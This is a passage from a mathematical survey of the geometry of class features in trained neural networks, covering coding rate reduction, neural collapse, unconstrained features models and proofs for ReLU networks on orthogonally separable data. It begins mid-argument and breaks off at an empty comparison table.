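The slope is zero at $x=0$, rises to a peak, and then falls. Beyond the peak, each additional unit of squared length adds less than the one before, which favours spreading the length over several dimensions. The second condition of the theorem ensures that an even split puts every dimension beyond the peak.

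This condition is slightly too weak. For two equally large classes in four dimensions with $d_1 = d_2 = 2$, it requires $\varepsilon$ below about 1.19. At $\varepsilon = 1.18$, two evenly filled dimensions per class give a reduction of 0.192, but one direction per class gives 0.214, which contradicts the theorem. The error is in the step of the proof that excludes singular values of zero. At a maximum, the slope at an empty dimension can be lower than at the others, but a sign error makes this look like a contradiction.

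The failure matters only at very coarse precision. In this example, single directions score higher than evenly filled planes only when $\varepsilon$ is above about 0.96, which means the accepted error is about as large as the features.

### Two classes in four dimensions

Extra dimensions make a large difference at the precision used for the plane, $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The table below compares three arrangements of two equally large, orthogonal classes in four dimensions, where $n/\varepsilon^2 = 400$. Each class extends equally along all of its dimensions.

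| Dimensions of the two classes | $R$ | $R_c$ | $\Delta R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 5.30 | 3.00 | 2.31 |
| 1 and 3 | 8.97 | 5.17 | 3.80 |
| 2 and 2 | 9.23 | 5.30 | 3.93 |

With one direction per class, the full set of features has two eigenvalues of 1/2, so $R = \ln 201$, and each class has one eigenvalue of 1, so $R_c = \tfrac12\ln 401$. With two dimensions per class, the full set has four eigenvalues of 1/4, so $R = 2\ln 101$, and each class has two eigenvalues of 1/2, so $R_c = \ln 201$.

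The approximation in the formula does not cause this difference. With the exact Gaussian rate from Huang and colleagues, the reduction is 2.30 for one direction per class and 4.61 for two dimensions per class, an even larger gap.

At any reasonably fine precision, maximising coding rate reduction makes the classes orthogonal, but each class gets a single direction only when there is no room for more. Ten classes in 128 dimensions, for example, have room for many more than one direction each.

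### Why neural collapse scores poorly

Chan and colleagues argue that neural collapse is not optimal for their objective, $R - R_c$. When all features of a class are identical, the class takes few bits to encode, so $R_c$ is low. But all the features together then span few dimensions, so $R$ is low too. In the four-dimensional example, going from two dimensions per class to one lowers $R_c$ by 2.31 and $R$ by 3.93, so the objective falls by 1.62.

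This argument requires more dimensions than classes. When the classes are equally large and there are as many dimensions as classes, collapsing each class to a single point achieves the maximum reduction if the points form an orthogonal frame. A simplex frame is also compatible with neural collapse, but it gives a smaller reduction. For three equally large classes in three dimensions at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, class means at right angles give a reduction of 4.07, while class means 120 degrees apart give 2.16 because they all lie in one plane.

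A lower score also does not imply worse classification, because a linear classifier can separate the classes without error in all the orthogonal arrangements in the table. Chan and colleagues argue for extra dimensions because they expect features that keep only what the labels require to be less robust to wrong labels and less useful for new tasks.

### A loss that ignores dimension

A related training objective requires orthogonality but gives no reward for extra dimensions. Lezama, Qiu and colleagues (2017), in *OLÉ*, proposed the orthogonal low-rank embedding loss

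$$L(Z) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(\Delta, \lVert Z_k\rVert_*\big) - \lVert Z\rVert_*.$$

The nuclear norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and $\Delta$ is a constant that Lezama and colleagues set to 1. Without $\Delta$, a network could reach zero loss by setting every feature to zero. If every class has a nuclear norm of at least $\Delta$, the lowest possible loss is zero, and any set of mutually orthogonal classes achieves it.

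An example with two classes of two features each shows that the number of dimensions makes no difference:

- If both features of each class equal the same unit vector, and the two class vectors are orthogonal, each class has norm $\sqrt2$ and the whole has norm $2\sqrt2$. The loss is 0.
- If the four features are four orthogonal unit vectors, each class has norm 2 and the whole has norm 4. The loss is again 0.
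- If each class has a single direction but the two directions are 60 degrees apart, the whole has norm $\sqrt3 + 1$, and the loss is about 0.10.

In practice, the features of each class occupied about one dimension in networks trained with this loss. Lezama and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, adding the loss to the standard classification loss. The features of the 10,000 validation images concentrated along ten directions. Angles between features were mostly near 0 degrees within a class and near 90 degrees between classes.

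The new loss has the same minimum for classes of any dimension, so it does not explain the single directions. These directions may come from the classification loss or from the path training took. Lezama and colleagues also used the new loss alone on three classes with three-dimensional features, where orthogonality by itself leaves only one line for each class.

### Local maxima and unequal classes

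The ReduNet theorem describes only the best arrangement, and gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the features in the direction that raises the score fastest, could stop somewhere worse. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Global Geometric Analysis of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction*, examined every point where it could stop. They replaced the fixed lengths with a penalty on squared length and maximised

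$$F(Z) = \Delta R(Z) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert Z\rVert_F^2,$$

where $\lambda$ is positive and below a limit that depends on the precision and the class sizes. They set no maximum dimensions for the classes.

At every local maximum, the classes are mutually orthogonal and the non-zero singular values within each class are equal. Every other point with zero slope is a strict saddle, where the objective increases in some direction. Gradient ascent from a random start almost surely avoids these saddles, so it ends with orthogonal classes. Buchanan and colleagues see this as an indirect explanation of why sufficiently expressive networks, when trained well on this objective, learn classes in separate subspaces.

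The number of dimensions that each class's features span is much less certain than their orthogonality. At a local maximum, a class can have one dimension, several or none, as long as the total fits in the space. Single orthogonal directions can therefore be a local maximum even when the space has plenty of room for more. This is because the slope $f'(0)$ is zero, so extending slightly into an unused dimension barely raises $\Delta R$, while the penalty grows immediately.

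When feature lengths are fixed instead of penalized, perfectly aligned classes are also a local maximum in the four-dimensional example with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. But once the features of a class spread by more than about 0.3 degrees into an unused dimension, they score higher than aligned features, and the score keeps rising until they fill both dimensions equally. Ordinary variation between samples could easily exceed 0.3 degrees.

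At a global maximum of $F$, the class dimensions add up to the smaller of the number of features and the dimension of the space. If the classes differ in size, the smallest ones take as many dimensions as they can and the largest may get none. Wang and colleagues ran gradient ascent on four classes with 30, 70, 40 and 60 features in 100 dimensions:

| Class size | Dimensions after gradient ascent | Dimensions at a global maximum |
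|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24 | 30 |
| 40 | 27 | 40 |
| 60 | 26 | 30 |
| 70 | 23 | 0 |

At the global maximum, all 70 features of the largest class would be zero vectors. Gradient ascent reached a local maximum that divides the space much more evenly, and Wang and colleagues note that this kind of solution may be preferable in applications. Fixing the total length of each class's features prevents them from all being zero.

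They also prove that the penalised and fixed-length problems have the same global maxima when the classes are equally large, but the proof requires the precision $\varepsilon$ to be extremely small. For four classes of 50 features in 100 dimensions, $\varepsilon$ must be below about $10^{-25}$, while their experiments use 0.5. At practical precisions, results about one problem therefore do not automatically apply to the other.

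Experiments with small networks trained on subsets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, tested whether the results also hold when a network produces the features. The value of $F$ matched the theoretical maximum to two decimal places. The largest cosine between directions from different class subspaces was at most 0.011.

### Results from 2026

The 2024 analysis did not establish how fast gradient ascent approaches a local maximum. In *A Local Geometric Analysis of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction via Error Bounds*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that near the set of local maxima, the distance to that set is at most a constant times the length of the gradient. A small gradient in that region therefore means the classes are nearly orthogonal. They also show that once close enough, suitable gradient methods shrink the remaining gap in the score by at least a constant factor at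 every step.

This guarantee does not automatically extend to training a network, which moves the features only indirectly, by adjusting parameters. The 2026 paper gives an extra condition that would be enough, namely that small parameter changes can move all training features independently, with a minimum strength in every direction. This condition requires at least as many parameters as there are feature entries in the whole training set, which is 6.4 million for 50,000 images with 128-dimensional features.

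Zhou and colleagues show that achieving the maximum coding rate reduction does not determine which properties of the input the features represent. In their example, each input has two binary properties. One always matches the label, while the other matches it during training but can reverse later. A network that uses only the unreliable property can still map the training classes to two orthogonal directions and achieve the maximum reduction. After a reversal, the features still lie on those two directions, but every sample lies on the other class's direction.

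They found a similar problem on Waterbirds, an image dataset in which 95% of the training images of waterbirds have water backgrounds and 95% of the landbird images have land backgrounds. A network trained to maximise coding rate reduction correctly classified only 46.8% of test images with the unusual backgrounds, which is worse than guessing.

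## Proofs about ordinary classifiers when features are free variables

Ordinary classifiers are trained with cross-entropy or squared error rather than the specialised objective of coding rate reduction. Most proofs about their best features use the unconstrained features model, a simplified training problem that leaves out every layer before the last and treats each training sample's feature as a free variable that the optimiser can place anywhere. The justification is that large networks can fit almost any labels on their training data, even random ones, so they can presumably produce almost any training features.

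### The model

Suppose there are $K$ classes with $n$ training samples each, or $N = Kn$ samples in total. The columns of $H$ are the features, which have $d$ entries each. The rows of $W$ are the classifier's weight vectors, and $b$ contains its offsets, which the literature calls the bias. The label of class $k$ is a vector with a 1 in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere, and the columns of $Y$ are the labels of all samples. With squared error, the problem is to minimise

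$$\frac{1}{2N}\lVert WH+b\mathbf{1}^\top-Y\rVert_F^2+\frac{\lambda_W}{2}\lVert W\rVert_F^2+\frac{\lambda_H}{2}\lVert H\rVert_F^2+\frac{\lambda_b}{2}\lVert b\rVert^2.$$

The first term measures how far the outputs are from the labels. The other terms penalise large weights, features and offsets.

These penalties imitate weight decay, the common practice of shrinking all parameters slightly at every training step. Real weight decay acts on the parameters of the earlier layers, not on the features. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022) defend penalizing the features instead in *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss*, noting that small weights in every layer imply short features if the inputs are bounded.

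### Why each class collapses to a point

A short argument shows that all features of a class coincide at the optimum. Massion and colleagues give it in the following form. Take any solution in which the features of a class differ, and replace each of them with the class mean $\mu$:

- The squared error does not rise. It is a convex function of the feature, which means that its value at an average is at most the average of its values.
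- The feature penalty falls, because $\sum_i\lVert h_i\rVert^2 = n\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\sum_i\lVert h_i-\mu\rVert^2$, and the last sum is positive whenever the features differ.

For example, the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a total squared length of 2, while two copies of their mean, (1/2, 1/2), have a total of 1. So any solution whose features vary within a class can be improved.

The argument treats each class separately, so it also covers classes of unequal size and other ways of encoding the labels. It also works for cross-entropy, which is convex in the feature too. But it needs the penalty on features, because otherwise they can differ in any direction that $W$ maps to zero without changing the loss. Tirer and Bruna point out in *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse* that gradient descent on squared error without penalties typically ends at solutions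 that have not collapsed.

The result is point collapse, but it gives no information about the angles between classes.

### How the bias penalty sets the angles

With squared error, the angles depend on how strongly the bias is penalised. Massion and colleagues present this result, which they take from a theorem by Zhou and colleagues. At about the same time, Tirer and Bruna solved the two extreme cases, no bias and an unpenalised bias.

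Suppose the feature space has at least $K$ dimensions, and let $c = K\sqrt{n\lambda_W\lambda_H}$ be less than 1. At every global minimum, the matrix of inner products between class means is proportional to

$$I_K-\frac{g}{K}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top,\qquad g=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\lambda_b\le \dfrac{c}{1-c},\\[2mm] \dfrac{c}{\lambda_b(1-c)} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of $K$ ones. The cosine between any two class means is therefore $-g/(K-g)$. Up to the threshold $c/(1-c)$, the class means form an exact simplex frame. Above it, they approach an orthogonal frame as the bias penalty grows.

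Take ten classes with 100 samples each, and set both weight penalties, $\lambda_W$ and $\lambda_H$, to 0.0005:

- The constant is $c = 10\sqrt{100\times0.0005^2} = 0.05$.
- The threshold is $0.05/0.95$, or about 0.053.
- At a bias penalty of 1, $g$ is also about 0.053, so the cosine is $-0.053/9.947$, or about −0.005.

| Bias penalty $\lambda_b$ | Cosine between class means | Angle |
|---|---|---|
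| 0 to 0.053 | −0.111 | 96.4° |
| 0.1 | −0.056 | 93.2° |
| 0.5 | −0.011 | 90.6° |
| 1 | −0.005 | 90.3° |
| no bias | 0 | 90° |

This pattern follows from the labels, which themselves form an orthogonal frame. Their mean, $(1/K,\dots,1/K)$, is a component that all classes share, and either the bias or the features can supply it. If the bias supplies it, the features only have to encode differences between classes, so the class means sum to zero and form a simplex frame. If the bias is penalized too heavily, the features must supply the shared component as well, which shifts all class means in a common direction and reduces the angles between them.

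The threshold arises because the penalties on $W$ and $H$ outweigh the benefit of small contributions from the features. With penalty $\lambda_b$, the bias supplies all but a fraction $\lambda_b/(1+\lambda_b)$ of the shared part. The features contribute nothing to the remainder if this fraction is at most $c$, or equivalently if $\lambda_b\le c/(1-c)$.

In this model, equal penalties on weights, features and bias always produce a simplex frame. If all three penalties equal $\lambda$, then $c = K\sqrt{n}\,\lambda$, so the threshold is larger than $\lambda$. The class means are nearly orthogonal only if the classifier has no bias or its bias is penalized much more than its weights.

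However, penalty values from real training runs don't carry over to the model. CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, has 100 classes with 500 training images each. If both weight penalties were 0.0005, $c$ would be 1.12, and when $c$ is above 1, the best solution sets all weights and features to zero.

Without a bias, classes of unequal size still have orthogonal means, but the means differ in length. The features of class $k$ become zero if $\sqrt{n_k}\le N\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H}$, where $n_k$ is the number of samples in the class, $N$ is the total number of samples, and $\lambda_W$ and $\lambda_H$ are the penalties. With 1,000 samples in total and both penalties at 0.005, this happens to any class with 25 samples or fewer.

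Gradient descent can find these solutions. Zhou and colleagues prove that without a bias, every point with zero slope is either a global minimum or a strict saddle that gradient descent can escape. With a bias, their proof covers feature spaces with more dimensions than classes. *Geometric Analysis of Unconstrained Feature Models with d = K* (Gu and Shen, 2024) extends this result to spaces with as many dimensions as classes, for both squared error and cross-entropy.

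### Cross-entropy gives a simplex frame

With cross-entropy, the optimum is a simplex frame whether or not the classifier has a bias. Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between class scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change it. A component shared by all the class means would lengthen the features without lowering the loss, so the penalties remove it.

Ji, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse*, object that a penalty on features is not equivalent to weight decay, and study cross-entropy without any penalties. The weights and features then grow without limit, so only their directions can converge. Once the loss is low enough that the model classifies every training sample correctly, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) approaches the direction of a stationary point of the problem of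 separating the classes by a fixed margin with the smallest possible weights and features.

The best solutions of that problem show neural collapse with a simplex frame. Gradient flow can get stuck at some of its worse stationary points, but Ji and colleagues show that the loss can still decrease from these points, so ordinary variation in training should lead away from them. The simplex frame therefore does not depend on the penalties, although the convexity argument for collapse does.

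### Non-negative features give an orthogonal frame

With a ReLU after the last hidden layer, the uncentred class means cannot form a simplex frame. Kini and colleagues prove that the optimum of the supervised contrastive loss is then an orthogonal frame. This loss trains unit-length features without a classifier, and it is low when features of the same class have large inner products and features of different classes have small ones.

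If a class has $n_c$ of the $N$ training samples, the loss of its sample $i$ is

$$\ell_i=\ln\sum_{j\ne i}e^{h_i^\top h_j}-a_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the average inner product between $h_i$ and the other features of its class. The proof finds the lowest possible value of $\ell_i$:

1. By convexity, the terms from the same class add up to at least $(n_c-1)e^{a_i}$.
2. Each term from another class is at least $e^0=1$, because non-negative features cannot have a negative inner product.
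3. Together these give $\ell_i\ge\ln\big(n_c-1+(N-n_c)e^{-a_i}\big)$, which is lowest when $a_i=1$.

The loss reaches this minimum only if all features of a class are identical and features of different classes are orthogonal. This is possible for all samples at once when there are at least as many dimensions as classes.

With the ReLU, the frame does not depend on the class sizes, because every pair of classes can be orthogonal at once. Without the ReLU, each pair would have the lowest loss if its features pointed in opposite directions, but three classes cannot all do this. The best compromise is a simplex frame if the classes are equally large, and it changes if they are not.

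Experiments support the result. Kini and colleagues trained networks on four image datasets, with up to 100 times as many samples in the largest classes as in the smallest. The class means approached an orthogonal frame in every case. When they trained on 1,000 handwritten digits in a single batch, the loss also approached the proven minimum.

Training usually splits the data into batches, and the loss compares only samples in the same batch. If the batches never change, many pairs of samples are never compared, and the features converge much less well to an orthogonal frame. Reshuffling the samples on every pass through the data largely avoids this.

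The ReLU did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-100 with equal classes, which was 72.3% with it and 72.2% without. But Kini and colleagues measured accuracy on features from an earlier layer, so these figures do not show how well the orthogonal features classify new images.

For squared error, Tirer and Bruna add a weight matrix and a ReLU between the free features and a classifier without a bias, and prove that the features after the ReLU form an orthogonal frame. The ReLU has a different role here, because squared error without a bias already favours that frame. The ReLU is compatible with it because the entries of an orthogonal frame can all be non-negative.

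Their proof assumes that the ReLU does not change the sum of the singular values of the feature matrix at the optimum. They confirmed this in all their numerical experiments but did not prove it. They did not apply the ReLU directly to the free features because negative entries would then receive no gradient and could never change.

*Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Feature Model* also finds orthogonal class means for cross-entropy with non-negative features. The means can differ in length when the classes have different numbers of examples.

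### More classes than dimensions

Neither an orthogonal frame nor a simplex frame fits when the number of classes exceeds the number of dimensions by more than one. With squared error, each class still collapses to a point, but Zhou and colleagues show that the class means then only approximate a simplex frame as closely as the available dimensions allow. Many arrangements approximate it equally well, including some that cannot classify all the training samples correctly.

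Four classes in a plane provide an example. These two arrangements have the same loss:

- The four class means are at the corners of a square, and the classifier separates all the classes.
- Three class means form a simplex frame and the fourth is the zero vector. The fourth class gets the same score for every label, so the classifier cannot identify it.

This is consistent with an experiment on CIFAR-10, where Zhou and colleagues varied the number of feature dimensions. Networks trained with squared error fitted the ten classes less well and were less accurate on test images when they had fewer than nine dimensions. Networks trained with cross-entropy performed similarly regardless of the number of dimensions.

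Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, explain the arrangement for cross-entropy when all features and weight vectors have length one. They divide the scores by a number called the temperature and let it approach zero. In this limit, the best weight vectors form a "softmax code", which maximises the smallest distance between any one vector and the convex hull of the others (the smallest convex region that contains them). For four classes in a plane, the code is a square. When the number of classes is at most one more than the number of dimensions, it is a simplex frame.

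Under further technical conditions, the features of each class also collapse to its weight vector. Jiang and colleagues observed this pattern in a network with ten-dimensional features trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, provided the temperature was low. Each class can therefore have its own direction even with ten times as many classes as dimensions, but at most ten of these directions can be mutually orthogonal.

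Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon*, use a related criterion, which minimises the largest inner product between any two weight vectors. They call the result a Grassmannian frame, but they define that term with absolute inner products and use signed ones in their theorem. For three classes in three dimensions, the definition gives right angles, while the theorem gives a simplex frame with angles of 120 degrees.

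Networks trained for coding rate reduction have the same shortage of dimensions when they sort many clusters on a circle, but their objective is different.

### Several free layers can make orthogonality suboptimal

The basic model has one weight matrix after the free features. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024) study $L$ weight matrices with ReLUs between them, squared error and no bias in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*. They prove that point collapse in the last hidden layer remains optimal, but that the orthogonal frame is not optimal when $L=3$ and there are at least ten classes, or when $L\ge4$ and there are at least six.

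The reason is that penalties on many layers favour features that use few dimensions. If $L$ matrices multiply to give a matrix with singular values $s_i$, the smallest possible sum of the squared entries of the $L$ matrices is $L\sum_i s_i^{2/L}$. With two matrices, this sum is 8 for either one singular value of 4 or four singular values of 1. With four matrices, it is still 8 for the single value but 16 for the four values. Orthogonal class means use one dimension per class, so their penalty grows relative to that of lower-dimensional features as the number of layers increases.

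The solution that Súkeník and colleagues construct is easiest to see with ten classes. Label each class with one of the ten pairs of the letters a to e:

1. In the middle layers, the mean of class ab has equal entries for a and b and zeros elsewhere. It is 60 degrees from the mean of ac and 90 degrees from the mean of cd. All ten class means fit into five dimensions.
2. The last hidden layer has units for each pair, which are active only for classes that share no letter with it. Class ab activates the units for cd, ce and de, while class ac activates those for bd, be and de.
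3. Classes ab and ac have one active pair in common out of three, so their cosine is 1/3 and their angle is 70.5 degrees. Classes ab and cd have none in common and are orthogonal.

The features of each class are orthogonal to those of three other classes and 70.5 degrees from those of the remaining six, even though all features within a class are identical. In the last hidden layer, the ReLU raises the number of dimensions from five to ten, which lets the classifier reproduce the labels.

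Gradient descent found such solutions. With $L=4$ and ten classes, the middle layers used five to eight dimensions, and the loss was lower than for an orthogonal frame. Súkeník and colleagues also trained complete networks with ordinary weight decay. One of the middle layers used eight or nine dimensions on CIFAR-10 and five to seven on MNIST. The features of each class collapsed in every layer.

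These networks had unusually large weight decay, 0.08 for CIFAR-10 and 0.04 for MNIST. Smaller weight decay or wider layers often led to full neural collapse, even though full collapse had a higher loss in the free-feature model. A trained network may therefore have an orthogonal frame because of the path training took, rather than because the frame is the best solution.

In *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, Garrod and Keating (2024) find a similar effect for cross-entropy with linear layers. The simplex frame is not optimal when $L=2$ and there are at least six classes, or when $L\ge3$ and there are at least four. For an even number of classes, one better arrangement pairs classes in opposite directions and sets different pairs at right angles, so that ten classes occupy only five lines.

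They also suggest why neural collapse is nevertheless common. With small penalties, some collapsed solutions have no direction in which the loss curves downwards, so gradient descent can settle there. As the layers widen, the set of collapsed solutions grows faster than the set of solutions with fewer dimensions. This makes collapsed solutions easier to find, although the argument about width is heuristic.

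The result also depends on the architecture. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) concludes that collapse is globally optimal for two widely used types of network, so the counterexamples for plain stacks of layers do not apply to all deep networks.

### The model has no inputs

The main objection to all these results is that the model leaves out the input data. It contains a feature for each training sample but no function that maps inputs to features. A held-out sample therefore has no feature in the model, so a proof that all training cats share one direction implies nothing about a new cat.

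Shuffling the labels of the training images changes neither the optimisation problem nor its solution. Zhou and colleagues cite experiments in which real networks also fitted random labels and showed neural collapse, and they take this as support for the model's account of training features. But random labels cannot be predicted for new images, so a network can show perfect collapse on the training data and still have chance accuracy on held-out samples.

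The model also assigns the same loss to solutions that differ only by a rotation or by which class gets which direction. Gao and colleagues found that real networks with equally good training performance but rotated or rearranged class directions had very different test performance. Jiang and colleagues found that training tends to place similar classes, such as cats and dogs, closer together than dissimilar ones, and that forcing a different assignment made the network worse.

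Tirer and Bruna acknowledge that the basic model may be unable to show how neural collapse helps with new data. They call for models that connect the features to a data distribution. Min and colleagues begin to do this by following the training of a small network on actual inputs.

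## Proofs that follow training on actual inputs

A real network computes its features from inputs, so the training data limit where those features can lie. Min and colleagues account for this in a network with one hidden layer. They prove that on suitable data, training moves each class's features onto a single ray and makes the features of different classes orthogonal. The orthogonality appears first, and the collapse to a ray happens later for a different reason.

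### The data and the network

The proof requires any two inputs of the same class to be less than 90 degrees apart, and any two inputs of different classes to be more than 90 degrees apart. Phuong and Lampert (2021), in *The Inductive Bias of ReLU Networks on Orthogonally Separable Data*, introduced a slightly weaker condition called orthogonal separability, which also allows inputs of different classes to be exactly 90 degrees apart.

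This is a strong condition. At most three directions in a plane can all be more than 90 degrees apart, and at most four in three-dimensional space, so the theorem cannot cover more than three classes on a circle or four on an ordinary sphere. Raw images also violate the condition, because their pixel values are never negative and so the inner product of two images cannot be negative.

The hidden layer has $p$ ReLU units and no offsets. Unit $j$ has input weights $w_j$ and output weights $v_j$, which gives

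$$h(x) = \big(\max(w_1^\top x, 0), \dots, \max(w_p^\top x, 0)\big), \qquad \text{output} = \sum_{j=1}^{p} v_j \max(w_j^\top x, 0).$$

All weights start very small, and the initialisation is balanced, meaning that $w_j$ and $v_j$ have the same length. Gradient flow preserves this balance. The loss is logistic or exponential for two classes and cross-entropy for more, with no penalty on the weights.

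### What the theorem states

Without a penalty the weights grow forever, so the theorem describes their limit after division by their total length. In that limit, three things hold for the training samples:

1. A sample $x$ of class $k$ has the feature $s_k\,(u_k^\top x)\,g_k$, where the unit vector $g_k$ is the same for the whole class. This is directional collapse.
2. The directions $g_k$ have no negative entries and are mutually orthogonal.
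3. The classifier's weights follow from the same directions. With two classes, the single weight vector is $s_+g_+ - s_-g_-$. With more, the weight vectors are proportional to the vectors $s_kg_k$ after subtraction of their mean.

The unit vector $u_k$ is the max-margin direction of class $k$, which means it maximizes the smallest inner product with the samples of the class. This maximum is the margin $\gamma_k$. The factor $s_k$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\gamma_k}$, so the samples that attain the margin have features of length proportional to $\sqrt{\gamma_k}$. If one class has four times the margin of another, its features at the margin are twice as long. The class means are therefore orthogonal but may differ in length, whereas an orthogonal frame requires equal lengths.

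### How classes become orthogonal

Six points on the unit circle show how training reaches this result. Class A, labeled +1, has inputs at −30, 0 and 30 degrees, and class B, labeled −1, has inputs at 150, 180 and 210 degrees. Inputs of the same class are at most 60 degrees apart and inputs of different classes are at least 120 degrees apart, so the data are orthogonally separable.

While the weights are small, the outputs are close to zero and every sample has about the same influence on the gradient. A unit with a positive output weight turns towards the sum of $y_ix_i$ over the samples that activate it, where $y_i$ is the label. Suppose its input weights point to 80 degrees:

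- The unit is active for inputs less than 90 degrees away, which are those at 0, 30 and 150 degrees.
- The sum is (1, 0) + (0.87, 0.5) − (−0.87, 0.5), or (2.73, 0), so the unit turns towards 0 degrees.
- As it passes 60 degrees, it becomes active for the input at −30 degrees and inactive for the one at 150 degrees.
- It is now active for all of class A and none of class B, and it keeps turning towards the average direction of class A.

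If a unit starts at the same 80 degrees but has a negative output weight, it turns the other way and ends up active only for class B. In other datasets, a unit can become inactive for every sample. It then receives no gradient and no longer affects the output.

Small initial weights matter because they give the units time to change direction before growing. If the initial scale is $\epsilon$, the weights stay small for a time proportional to $\ln(1/\epsilon)$. After a finite time, each active unit responds to only one class, and this separation lasts for the rest of training. Samples from different classes then share no active units, so their features are exactly orthogonal.

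Each class needs at least one unit, or all its features become zero. An argument by Phuong and Lampert implies that if the signs of the output weights are random, the probability that a given class ends up with no unit is at most $(3/4)^p$, where $p$ is the number of units. This bound is about 6% for 10 units and less than one in a million for 50.

*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) proves that, for regression on mutually orthogonal inputs, training moves from one saddle point of the loss to the next and adds one new non-zero unit with each move. Units therefore do not always turn in a single early phase.

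### How each class moves onto one ray

Suppose class A now has two units with input weights of length one, at 10 and −10 degrees. If we leave out the units for class B, the input at 30 degrees has the feature (0.94, 0.77) and the input at −30 degrees has (0.77, 0.94). These features are about 12 degrees apart, although both are already orthogonal to every feature of class B.

From this point on, the units of class A act as a linear network, because the ReLU no longer changes their outputs on class A and they output zero on class B. The gradient for each unit is the same weighted sum of class A's inputs, multiplied by that unit's output weight. All the units therefore grow in a common direction, and their initial differences affect their directions less and less. If both units in the example grow by 10 along 0 degrees, they point less than one degree to either side of it, and the two features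 are about one degree apart.

The common direction converges to the max-margin direction, because the samples with the lowest scores contribute most to the gradient late in training. But convergence is slow. Phuong and Lampert show that the squared length of the weights grows as the logarithm of training time, so doubling the squared length requires squaring the training time.

They also tested the two-class theory with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which takes finite steps, each computed on a random batch of samples. They trained a network with 100 units on 500 orthogonally separable points in 20 dimensions. Afterwards, the matrix of input weights had only two singular values noticeably above zero, one for each class. Most units had a cosine above 0.9 with their max-margin direction, which still allows an angle of up to 26 degrees. Directional collapse only requires the units of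 a class to align with one another, which can happen before they reach the max-margin direction.

Small initialisation is essential to the proof but may matter less for the final classifier. *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (2021) shows that, for two orthogonally separable classes, all stationary points of the margin problem that have at least one unit per class give the same function.

### Why feature lengths still vary

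When all the units of class A point to 0 degrees, the length of a feature is proportional to the horizontal coordinate of its input. With one unit per class and a common scale, the six features are:

| Input angle | Class | Feature | Feature scaled to length one |
|---|---|---|---|
| −30° | A | (0.87, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 0° | A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 30° | A | (0.87, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 150° | B | (0, 0.87) | (0, 1) |
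| 180° | B | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 210° | B | (0, 0.87) | (0, 1) |

The features differ in length even though all inputs have length one. Inputs of different lengths add more variation, because a ReLU layer without offsets doubles its output when its input doubles and so can never map $x$ and $2x$ to the same non-zero feature. Scaling every feature to length one removes both kinds of variation, leaving point collapse with an orthogonal frame.

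Min and colleagues note that the theorem extends to units with offsets if the data remain orthogonally separable after appending a 1 to every input, which adds 1 to every inner product. For inputs of length one, the result is never negative, so the extension does not apply to points on a unit circle or sphere.

### More than two classes

With three or more classes, each output weight $v_j$ is a vector that turns together with $w_j$, and the proof needs two further conditions. One concerns the data. Let $\mu_s$ be the smallest cosine within a class, let every cosine between classes be at most $-\mu_d$, and let $r$ be the ratio of the longest input to the shortest. The condition is

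$$\frac{r^2}{\mu_d\,\mu_s^2} < 2K-3.$$

For three equally spaced classes on a circle, this limits each class to an arc of just under 10 degrees, while orthogonal separability alone would allow almost 30.

The other condition requires every unit to start roughly aligned with one class. For three classes, each unit's output weights must be within about 41 degrees of one of the three directions of a simplex frame. A random vector meets this requirement with probability 3/8, so a network with 50 random units will almost certainly violate the condition. Min and colleagues suggest starting each unit from a training sample and its label instead. They believe the condition on the data is an artefact of the proof.

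### Experiments with digits and photographs

Min and colleagues tested the theorem on the MNIST digits 0, 1 and 2. After they subtracted the mean image, most pairs of images of the same digit had a positive cosine, and most pairs of different digits had a negative one. They then trained a network with 50 hidden units for 50 passes through the data, starting from random weights with a standard deviation of 0.001.

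The units formed three groups, and the average input weights of each group resembled the average image of one digit. The three main directions of variation reproduced the features with a relative error of about 0.2%, compared with 61% for the original images. The features had therefore become almost three-dimensional, which is consistent with three rays but also with three classes spread throughout a three-dimensional space. The evidence for rays comes from a plot of 1,000 features along these directions. Because the initialisation was random, the result also suggests that the alignment condition is not necessary in practice.

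In another experiment, Min and colleagues tested whether normalisation strengthens collapse. They replaced the final layer of two standard image classifiers, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, with a two-layer ReLU network of width 1,000, and trained each classifier on MNIST and CIFAR-10, five times per setting. Adding RMSNorm, which rescales every vector to a fixed length, before the new layers substantially lowered NC1, the ratio of scatter within classes to scatter between them.

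They interpret this as stronger directional collapse, but NC1 also falls when feature lengths become more equal. They normalised the inputs to the two-layer network, not the hidden features they measured. As the six points show, inputs of equal length can still have features of unequal length.

### Proofs under other assumptions

Other proofs include the input data but use different networks and objectives. *Beyond Unconstrained Features* (Hong and Ling, 2024) determines when the best solution for a shallow ReLU network has collapsed. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues, 2025) analyses gradient descent in deep networks with a very wide first layer. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues, 2024) studies a method that builds a network layer by layer.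 The table uses $N$ for the total number of training samples.

| Proof | Data | Width | Regularisation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
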